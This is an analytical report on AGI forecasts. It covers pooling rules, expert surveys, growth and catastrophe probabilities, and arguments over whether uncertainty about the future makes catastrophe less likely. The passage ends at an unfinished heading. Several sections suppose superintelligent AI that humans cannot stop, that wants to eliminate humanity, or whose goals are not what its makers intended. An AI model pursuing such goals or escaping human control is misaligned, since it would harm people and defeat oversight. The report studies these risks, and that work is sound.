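AGI forecasters do borrow from one another. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead updated their forecasts for the AI Futures Project. One input was how long AI's boost to programmers' speed takes to double. Survey figures from the AI company Anthropic suggested about three and a half months, but Kokotajlo used five, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher whose judgement he respects. One reader of the Forethought essay tries to avoid setting off "deference cascades" by stating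 probabilities close to those they would hold without deferring.

Forecasters are often sensible to defer to one another, but deference makes their forecasts more similar without adding evidence. Their disagreement then shrinks while the error they share stays the same. This weakens any argument based on how many forecasters hold a view, but it doesn't justify a narrow forecast, because the real uncertainty is larger than the disagreement suggests.

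The August update also shows how hard it is to interpret agreement between methods. The team used three methods to estimate when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The dates were close together, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Halstead thought the model was overconfident. He lowered its estimated chance of reaching this milestone by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly to allow for things nobody had thought of.

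Unequal expertise is a better reason to resist Ord's conclusion, since a forecaster who knows more than her critics needn't give their forecasts equal weight. But she has to discount them very heavily before their disagreement stops mattering. If the low growth forecaster gets 80% of the weight and the other two get 10% each, the mean of the combined forecast falls to 5.6%, but its standard deviation is still 8.7 percentage points. If she gets 98% and the others get 1% each, the standard deviation is about 3 points, three times that of her own forecast. That figure exaggerates how much the combined forecast differs from hers, though, since nearly all the probability still lies close to 2%.

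Taking other views into account doesn't always change much. The same reader of Ord's essay gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. Deferring to others makes the reader's distribution a bit wider and its median later, but also raises the probability of a very early date.

People with the same evidence and the same model can still disagree. One member of the AI Futures Project attributed the biggest remaining disagreement with Kokotajlo about automated coding to "a pure vibes-level difference". It is hard to say who the expert is when a disagreement rests on intuition.

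Some disagreement is only about words. Suppose two people agree that one milestone will arrive around 2030 and a harder one around 2040, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. If one of them calls the earlier milestone AGI and the other uses the term for the later one, their pooled "AGI dates" have a standard deviation of 5.4 years, even though they agree on when both milestones will arrive. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Ord lists mixing definitions in this way as a common mistake. His own date of 2038 is for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has at least doubled the pace of science, which isn't quite what Kokotajlo was forecasting. Since August, Kokotajlo and his colleagues have also made their forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

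Conditions matter even more for growth forecasts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* attributes the huge range of these forecasts largely to AI researchers expecting AGI when most economists don't. For example, an AI researcher and an economist might agree that growth would be 20% with AGI and 2% without it. If the researcher thinks AGI is 90% likely and the economist thinks it is 10% likely, they will forecast growth of 18.2% and 3.8%, even though they agree about what would follow AGI.

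### From dates to what comes afterwards

Ord's argument is about when AI will transform the world, and it applies only partly to what the world will be like afterwards. Ord observes that if the change came in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies would probably be the ones we know, whereas by 2035 China might be ahead in chips and unemployment might be in double digits. Uncertainty about the date therefore creates uncertainty about the starting conditions, though different starting conditions could still lead to similar outcomes.

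A date for very capable AI also doesn't tell us when its effects will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between capability, deployment and the transformation of society. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant new graduate, with little experience of any particular job. He guessed that it could need anywhere from six months to 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the work.

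People can also check forecasts of dates against progress so far. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has been advancing at roughly 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, and its forecasters have adjusted their dates accordingly. Nobody can yet grade a forecast of how power or wealth will be distributed after AGI, so it is harder to show that someone with an unusual view is wrong, or that she is as reliable as other forecasters. The relevant knowledge is scattered among computer scientists, economists, historians and others, and few people are expert in more than a little of it.

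So there is a good case for not being confident about the aftermath, but that isn't a reason to spread probability evenly across everything between the rival views. Someone torn between the dates 2030 and 2045 can reasonably give 2037 a fair share of her probability, because it lies between them. But if one forecaster expects human extinction and another expects prosperity, their disagreement is no reason to think that half of humanity will survive.

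### The choice of pooling rule

All the pools so far were plain averages (arithmetic means). Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. This means multiplying the N forecasters' odds together, taking the Nth root, and converting the result back into a probability.

Different rules for combining forecasts can give very different answers. If one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, the arithmetic mean is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. If the first person lowers her estimate to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean falls only to about 25%, but the geometric figure falls to about 1%.

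An older set of forecasts shows how much this can matter. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. It divided the path from AGI to a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control system into six steps, and respondents estimated how likely each step was if the earlier ones had happened. The author then used a computer to create 5,000 artificial forecasts, each made by picking a respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six together.

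The geometric mean of odds across these forecasts was about 1.6%, the essay's headline figure. Their arithmetic mean was about 9.7%, six times as high. The essay also gives a figure of 18.7%, which comes from taking the geometric mean of odds for each of the six questions and then multiplying the results, so it isn't the arithmetic mean of the same forecasts. When respondents were asked directly for the overall probability, the geometric mean of odds was 23.2%. These answers predate several generations of AI, and this report uses them to show how the averaging rule affects the result.

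Both rules have respectable arguments behind them. If you think that exactly one forecaster has the right probability, and that each is equally likely to be that person, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean. The advantage of the geometric rule is that it gives the same answer whether forecasters pool before or after seeing new evidence. Suppose the forecasters at 1% and 50% both see evidence that multiplies their odds by ten. Under the arithmetic rule, pooling before they see it gives 77% and pooling afterwards gives 50%, unless they also give more weight to whoever had better predicted the evidence.

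For whole distributions, the choice even determines whether disagreement adds any width. Here are the three growth forecasts again, treated as bell curves and combined in three ways:

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability of growth above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the curves | 14% | 12.3 points | 33% |
| Geometric mean of the curves | 3.7% | 1.6 points | almost zero |
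| Independent measurements, as with the river | 3.7% | 0.9 points | almost zero |

The geometric mean gives little probability to any outcome that even one forecaster considers nearly impossible. The low forecaster sees 30% growth that way, so her forecast almost rules it out of the pooled result, even if others consider it likely. Anyone who describes a pooled forecast as wide or narrow therefore has to say how they pooled it.

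*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* draws a bolder conclusion from the artificial forecasts, that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. It bases this on the fact that just over half of the forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or more. This treats differences between people as if they were differences between possible worlds. An artificial forecaster may also combine an optimist's answer to one question with a pessimist's answer to the next, producing a view no real person would hold. Respondents could give only one number per question, although some said their real views had two peaks, so the survey couldn't record how unsure each of them was. The result also depended heavily on a few very low answers. Leaving out the lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised the 1.6% to about 7%.

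## What do experts disagree about when they picture the world after AGI?

Most surveys about AGI cover when it will arrive, but a few also cover what experts expect the world to be like afterwards. Many experts give some weight to both wonderful and terrible outcomes, so much of the spread is within each person's answer. Most of them therefore differ from the three growth forecasters, who were each fairly sure of a different future.

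### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in autumn 2023. The 2,778 respondents had recently published in leading AI venues and made up about 15% of the researchers contacted. One question asked them to assume that machines will eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction).

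Optimists and pessimists in this survey often agree about what could happen but differ over how likely it is. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Nearly half of the optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least that chance. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, but the mean was 9% because a minority gave much higher figures, including one respondent in ten who said 25% or more.

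Grace and colleagues also asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 16.2%, with a standard deviation between respondents of 23 percentage points. These two figures are enough to separate disagreement from individual uncertainty, using the formula for splitting a pool's variance. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the pooled forecast has a variance of 0.162 × 0.838, or about 0.136. The variance of the answers is 0.23², or about 0.053. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 39% of the total variance, and the respondents' own uncertainty for the other 61%. Disagreement's share was 40% and 43% in two other versions of the question, and 92% among the three growth forecasters.

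The exact percentages are not very reliable, because small changes in wording altered them. The median answer was 10% when the question was about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, but 5% when it was about the same outcomes caused by AI advances of any kind, even though the second category includes the first. Different respondents answered the two versions, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers, not any individual's. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked.

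The survey also suggests that people can revise their timelines without changing their views about outcomes. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, respondents' combined forecast for when such machines would have a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047. The mean probability of extinction or disempowerment only rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. When respondents divided 100% among possible outcomes, the mean for extremely bad ones did fall, from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed about the same.

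These answers are now three years old. Katja Grace ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey that the results were "coming soon". More recent views on outcomes come from individuals and smaller panels.

### One forecaster's odds in full

Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, published an unusually complete list of his own probabilities in 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he estimates both when it will arrive and how long various later changes will take:

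| Event | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | within 3 years of AGI | within 10 years | no figure |
| AI is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | within 1 year | within 4 years | within 10 years |
| AI could advance technology by a century in one year | within 2 years | within 10 years | within 50 years |
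| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | within 3 years | within 10 years | within 50 years |

All of this assumes no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause in AI research. Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on dates, so his dates aren't independent of those in the previous section.

His odds on outcomes are just as spread out. He calls the last event in the table the point of no return, and he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance (24% overall) that something else will permanently limit what humanity can achieve, such as a dictatorship with abhorrent values or a war on the way to superintelligence. He also gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will seem like a utopia to the people living in it. That leaves at least 16% for futures that are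 neither ruined nor utopian, and more if some of the limited futures seem like utopias to the people in them.

Alexander also tells a single most likely story, in which AGI arrives in 2031, more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s, superintelligence appears at about the same time, and economic output then rises sharply. His full forecast is wider than this story, because by his own numbers there is a 25% chance that AGI won't exist by 2045.

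Some of this spread depends on what people do. Alexander thinks a well-funded team with years to work on making AI share human values would lower the risk of doom by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team that its company treats as an afterthought. Some of the estimates are also less precise than they look. He says he puts the risk of doom at a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below 20% if a pause is possible, but rounds both to 20%.

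### How large an effect, and how dangerous?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as from superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. They rated the impact on a scale that Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI will rank with electricity, 24% that it will rank with agriculture, and 11% that it will rank with the rise of humans, which leaves 30% for anything smaller.

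The superforecasters' averages were within three points of the experts' on each of these levels. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of the answer they gave when the institute first asked, nine months earlier, although the average rose in both groups.

This scale measures how much AI will change the world, and it says nothing about whether the change will be good. In the next survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes, panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. They did so for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks. The median experts' answers were:

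| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

So the forecast for deaths on this scale over the century differs fivefold depending on what AI can do in 2030. Political forecasts also depend on AI progress. If it is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay about the same.

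### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tests whether growth forecasts differ only because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. If so, the two groups would give similar forecasts once they assumed the same AI capabilities.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public took part in a forecasting survey. They first gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the US economy both overall and under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, which would count as AGI on many definitions. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and every group considered it the least likely of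 the three.

These are the median forecasts for annual growth in the late 2040s:

| Group | Overall | If AI progress is rapid | Typical 80% range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Even when they assume very capable AI, economists and AI experts give different median forecasts, but their ranges overlap a great deal. Karger and colleagues found that differences between groups were small compared with differences within them. They also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it. Beliefs about the pace of AI progress played a smaller part. This contradicts the explanation that experts disagree mainly because some expect AGI and others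 don't.

Economists who expected little extra growth most often argued that new technologies take decades to raise productivity, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. By contrast, Karger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which growth after AGI could exceed 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute the gains.

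At least in the short run, the economists' pooled range is wide mainly because each economist is uncertain, not because they disagree with each other. For growth up to 2029 under rapid progress, their typical individual range ran from 1.2% to 5.5%. Pooling all their distributions gave a range of 1.2% to 6.4%, only about a fifth wider.

The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but the study's final sample included only 121. They also capped growth at 10% when pooling the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate. The AI experts' pooled range extended to that cap, so the study is a poor guide to how much people disagree about explosive growth.

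The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, but many of the forecasts are for 2050. Two people who assume the same AI in 2030 may still disagree about how much better it will be by 2050. The study would probably count this as disagreement about economic effects, even though it is about AI. The finding is still good evidence that agreeing about the near future of AI wouldn't make experts agree about the economy.

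Forecasts for the labour market show the same pattern. About 62% of American adults have a job or are looking for one. The median economist expects this share to fall to about 58% by 2050, or to 55% if AI progress is rapid. But in the rapid case, the economists' pooled forecasts give about a one in seven chance that the share will be below 45%.

### Three questions that divide forecasters

One part of RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* covers why people expect different things. Language models drafted most of this review, and the researchers checked and revised it. The review identifies three cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's forecasts.

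Experts disagree first about whether more computing power and data will be enough to turn today's methods into AGI, or whether new ideas will be needed. The answer mostly affects when AGI arrives. Recent results suggest that experts' forecasts have been too cautious. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey was over.

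Experts disagree about how quickly AGI would spread through the economy. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but factories didn't become much more productive until two to four decades after they began to adopt electricity. People who expect AGI to spread quickly argue that it could do much of the work of installing itself, for example by adapting to each company's systems. People who expect it to spread slowly point to regulation, legal liability, public opposition, and the time it takes to build robots and factories. Economic statistics can't yet settle the disagreement, because if AI has little measurable effect on them, it may be a weak technology or a powerful one in its early years, as electricity was.

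The remaining disagreement is about takeoff, or how quickly AI would keep improving once it reached human level. Some think that if AI can do AI research, years of progress might take months. Others expect a shortage of chips, data or ideas to slow it down, so that a decade or more could pass between AI that can do all research and AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. Under a well-known definition by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be more than five times as fast as the median economist's forecast for the rapid scenario.

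Even in a fast takeoff, AI might spread slowly, improving enormously inside a few laboratories while ordinary life hardly changes. An economist who expects little growth and an AI researcher who expects superintelligence could then both be right for a time.

Differing definitions add to the confusion. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two questions sound nearly the same, but respondents' 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and the researchers don't know why. Alexander and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also define AGI differently. The panel predicted when most of its own members would agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at almost all the non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than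 five times the cost. The median expert gives this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it does happen, expects it in 2050, sixteen years after Alexander's median for AGI.

Clearer definitions would remove only part of the disagreement. According to RAND's review, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about dates and risks.

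### The same next few years, different worlds afterwards

In November 2025 the team that wrote *AI 2027* and two of its best-known critics, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, tried to work out where they agreed. Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will bring gradual improvements like those of earlier technologies. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, perhaps with superintelligence and swarms of machines that collect energy around the Sun.

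In their joint essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) all expect AI to be a tool much like other technologies until strong AGI arrives, if it does. They expect it to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028, but they don't think high scores will mean that it can automate real jobs. They also expect that, until at least 2029, AI will fail at some routine real-world tasks and be unsuitable where failure is unacceptable.

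Almost all of this concerns the time before strong AGI. Both sides could see the next few years go roughly as they expected and still disagree about what comes next, so near-term events are a weak test of their views about the world after AGI, unless strong AGI arrives soon.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, rejects six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*. Two are about speed: that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that strict limits will hold back its progress. The third is that superintelligence is impossible or close to meaningless, and the fourth is that people can keep AI safe by controlling it, even if it doesn't share their goals. The last two are about how seriously to take speculative or distant risks. So even if both camps agreed on when each new capability would appear, they could still disagree about how dangerous it was and what to do about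 it.

### When, how and how good

Some people who seem to disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen may really disagree about when. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated risks to humanity. The experts were much more worried about AI than the superforecasters, and the two groups were still far apart after months of structured discussion. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues then brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk over the next century, to find out why (*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, FRI, 2024). After interviewing Ezra Karger, who worked on both projects, 80,000 Hours concluded that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years (*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, 2024).

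A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.05% every year gives it about a 5% chance within a century but about 39% within a thousand years, so she could seem sceptical or very worried depending on the period she is asked about. Similarly, in the 2023 survey's questions about an intelligence explosion, many people who doubted a sudden change still expected a huge one. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after machines could do every task, but 80% for thirty years after.

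Experts would still disagree about how AI's effects will unfold even if they all used the same deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that panellists who gave high odds of catastrophe and those who gave low odds agreed that faster AI progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before one killed a tenth of humanity, while others thought this less likely. Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before it is too late to stop AI, a disaster or near-disaster will frighten people about AI as much as the September 11 attacks frightened them about terrorism. In the economists' dispute, people who assume the same AI in 2030 still disagree about whether companies, workers and governments will let it change much.

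People can also agree about what will happen but disagree about whether it is good. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Yet 68% of the experts, almost the same share as among the public, expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, so at least a quarter of the experts expected both. Someone who shared their forecasts but cared more about friendship than productivity could reasonably call the same future bad.

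Alexander gives a 40% chance that the world in 2100 will seem like a utopia to its inhabitants, but only a 20% chance that it will also seem like one to us. In the other 20%, people might be very happy because superintelligent AI keeps them entertained, while losing things that we consider an important part of being human. Two people could accept all his predictions about events and still differ by 20 percentage points on the chance that things turn out well.

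## Does not knowing how events will unfold make a bad outcome less likely?

Forecasts of the world after AGI vary so widely that some people take none of them very seriously, including forecasts of catastrophe. People who dismiss a catastrophe because nobody can see that far ahead often end up making their own forecast, that things will go fairly well, even though their position sounds modest.

### Cowen's case for agnosticism

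The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known argument of this kind in March 2023 on his blog, Marginal Revolution, and The Free Press later reprinted it. Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, begins by pointing out that nobody had any real idea at the start of the changes that printing or fossil fuels would bring. The printing press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. People can forecast the short-term effects of such technologies imperfectly, but Cowen thinks nobody is good at forecasting even the medium term.

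He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely.

Cowen also argues that clever people talk themselves into expecting ruin because destroying things is easier than creating them, which makes a story of destruction easier to tell. That story takes one word, "boom!", whereas nobody can describe how billions of people, companies and governments would adapt to a new technology and still function together. So the longer someone reasons about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic she becomes, whether or not the danger is real.

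This point holds even if one rejects the rest of the argument. A scholar in 1450 couldn't have explained how a society full of cheap books would work. Someone who expects disaster mainly because she can't picture things going well may only have found the limits of her imagination. That is a reason to give her prediction less weight, but it isn't evidence that things will go well.

Cowen doesn't think people should ignore the danger. He supports research on alignment, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and has funded some of it. He also anticipates the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land. He replies that nobody can stay on the ground. Americans have lived through an unusually calm period, without radical technological change and with their country dominant, and he expects that calm to end whatever they do about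 AI. This is relevant to whether to go ahead with AI, because that decision depends on the alternatives, but it doesn't make a bad outcome from AI less likely.

Cowen himself expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, and he thinks it can help with other threats to humanity and perhaps extend American dominance. If nobody can foresee AI's medium-term effects, these forecasts are doubtful too. He could reasonably defend them by saying that major technologies have usually done more good than harm, so AI probably will too, however the details turn out. But he would then be forecasting the overall result without being able to foresee the details, and pessimists can do that too.

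### The record of long-range forecasts

Long-range forecasts of technology have a poor record. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea that technology is heading for a sudden transformation back to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration, which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That hasn't happened, although the date looks less implausible now than it once did.

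People who expect progress to level off have made mistakes too. Theodore Modis argues that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to settle at about 72% of the population. In the United States it has since reached about 92%, although Modis had warned that his forecast was only notional.

Fisher and Severini conclude that disagreement about whether AGI will transform society is mostly about how history works, and that technical expertise can't settle it. They put a heavy burden of argument on those who expect a transformation. They deliberately leave aside whether a transformation would be good or bad, so their history supports Cowen's doubts about forecasting but not his optimism.

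One of the examples also shows that a forecaster can predict an outcome without predicting how it will come about. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that machines would surpass humanity, but that the technical path to this could not yet be predicted and was "not important". His forecast may have been wrong, but it was consistent with not knowing the path.

### An alien starship

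Scott Alexander replied to Cowen within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), which describes the fallacy of arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He says people had long reasoned about the arrival of AGI in the same way, treating their ignorance of the date as a reason to think it was far off.

This is a little unfair to Cowen, who predicted large disruptions and argued for going ahead partly on the grounds that we can't stand still. But he did use uncertainty to play down one particular outcome, and Alexander looks for a version of the argument that would justify this. He tests each version by imagining that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. People would have no idea what was about to happen, and they wouldn't find that comforting.

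Perhaps Cowen is relying on a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. Humanity has made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has wiped it out, so one might start with a risk of extinction near 0% and demand strong evidence before raising it. Alexander replies that about a dozen times, a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human-like one, and each time the earlier species disappeared, which gives a base rate of 100%. Both comparisons are loose, because a species that gradually evolves into another hasn't been killed by it, and no earlier invention could make plans of its own. Choosing between them takes an argument about what AGI is like, which Cowen's appeal to uncertainty was supposed to make unnecessary.

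Or perhaps the idea is that we should treat the chance that AI will kill us as zero until someone proves it will. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. There was also no evidence that it couldn't, because nobody had studied the question.

The remaining possibility is that Cowen is counting possible futures. If there are a hundred and extinction is only one of them, it might seem to have a 1% chance.

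### Why counting futures fails

The aliens might want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. They might have died long ago, or they might kill everyone. If we list ninety-nine harmless stories and one deadly one and count them equally, we get a risk of 1%. We could halve that by thinking up another hundred harmless stories, without learning anything about the ship. If we instead divided "they kill everyone" in the original list into ninety-nine methods, we would get 50%.

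The rule behind this kind of counting is to give possibilities equal probabilities if you have no reason to favour one over another. The economist John Maynard Keynes named it the principle of indifference. He also saw that the probabilities depend on how you divide up the possibilities. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) retells Keynes's example of a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Treating the three alike gives France a probability of 1/3. But if you group Ireland and Great Britain together as the British Isles, France gets 1/2.

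Using the most detailed list of possibilities doesn't always fix this. It works for two fair coins, where "one head" covers two of the four equally likely results, because we know how coins behave. But many quantities have no most detailed list. *Problems for Probability*, a set of teaching notes by Norton, gives the example of the colour of an unseen book. Equal ranges of wavelength correspond to unequal ranges of frequency, so someone who spreads her probability evenly over one has spread it unevenly over the other.

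Growth after AGI raises the same problem. Suppose someone knows only that the economy will grow by between 2% and 30% a year. If she spreads her probability evenly over growth rates, growth has a 71% chance of exceeding 10%. But she could also describe the range by how long the economy takes to double, from 35 years down to about 2.6. If she spreads her probability evenly over doubling times instead, that chance is only 14%.

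Alexander's own rule runs into this trouble. He says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. He uses this to challenge Cowen, because anyone who gives a lower figure must be relying on something besides ignorance. But the rule also gives 50% to each of three statements about the world after AGI: that humanity dies out, that it lives under a permanent dictatorship, and that it lives in a lasting utopia. At most one can be true, yet their probabilities add up to 150%. Norton gets the same total by asking whether the book is red, black or blue.

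Other ways of representing ignorance give extinction almost no probability. If the number of people alive in 2100 is equally likely to be any whole number from zero to ten billion, the chance that it is zero is about one in ten billion. So total ignorance supports neither 1% nor 50%. Norton concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance, because someone completely ignorant would believe "France" and "France or Ireland" to exactly the same degree, which a probability distribution allows only if Ireland has no chance. Weatherson (2005) likewise objects in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that principles of indifference usually confuse uncertainty with risk.

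Some pessimists also count possibilities, arguing that an AI could have any of an enormous number of goals, that very few of these are compatible with human survival, and that a superintelligent AI will therefore probably kill us. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the answer depends on how one imagines picking a goal at random. The author guesses that, of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs. Yet clever animals often have legs, because evolution doesn't pick sequences at random, just as training doesn't pick an AI's goals at random.

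In the comments, a defender of counting arguments replies that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of dividing up the possibilities, unless one builds in a lot of information that favours them. The author calls this a counting argument about counting arguments, but accepts that counting provides some evidence, though less the further it strays from how people actually train AI. That seems right. If friendly goals are rare, someone has to explain how training finds them, which may be easy or hard to do.

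The same commenter also doubts that anyone is completely ignorant about AI. Nearly anyone would risk a cent to win a billion dollars on a bet that superintelligence won't kill everyone in a world whose fate doesn't affect them, so they must think survival is at least slightly likely. Bets on less extreme terms would further narrow the range of probabilities they could hold, though perhaps not to a single number.

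### When failure is the default

Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, explains how someone can be unsure of almost every detail and still be confident of the result. In what he calls a default-success situation, accidents are rare and usually happen only when several things go wrong at once. Modern aviation is like this because engineers have spent decades making it safe. In a default-failure situation, things go wrong unless someone gets everything right. When Langosco writes an unfamiliar kind of program, it usually crashes on the first run, and if he fixes one bug, another is enough to crash it again. He can predict the crash without knowing which bugs will cause it.

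Suppose a project has five independent parts, and an observer knows so little about them that she gives each an even chance of failing. The project has about a 3% chance of failing if all five parts must fail to bring it down, and about a 97% chance if one failure is enough. She knows equally little about the parts in both cases, so the difference comes from how many of them must fail.

Langosco thinks failure is the default in first attempts and in contests with a capable adversary, as in computer security, and that AGI is both. So he says that when one person predicts catastrophe and another replies that the future is hard to predict, their real disagreement is about whether failure is the default for AGI, not about how uncertain the future is. If a company's security engineers don't understand their own system, that is hardly a reason to think it secure. He adds that people who were about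 90% sure in February 2020 that covid would be a disaster were right, although they got many of the details wrong.

He also argues that a forecast of 90% isn't much bolder than one of 10%. Suppose we start by giving a new technology a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out humanity. Raising this to 10% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 1,100. Going from 10% to 90% takes evidence that multiplies them by only another 81. Someone who started that low and reached 10% has therefore accepted most of the argument.

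A commenter objects that Langosco has assumed what he needed to show. The commenter says the main dispute is whether ordinary accidents are a good guide to the end of humanity, and anyone who thought they were would already accept a high risk. The commenter adds that failure is the default only if one assumes that a mistake would produce a superintelligent machine with a random goal, and that sceptics reject this assumption. Langosco agrees that his post shouldn't persuade a sceptic by itself and that the case for putting AGI among the things that fail by default has to come from elsewhere.

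The example of the program also leaves out that programmers fix the bugs after a crash and try again, and most software ends up working. One commenter asks whether people will get repeated chances to correct an AI. A project that nearly always fails at first can still end well, as printing arguably did despite the religious wars, but only if the early failures are small enough to survive.

### What to believe if the model is wrong

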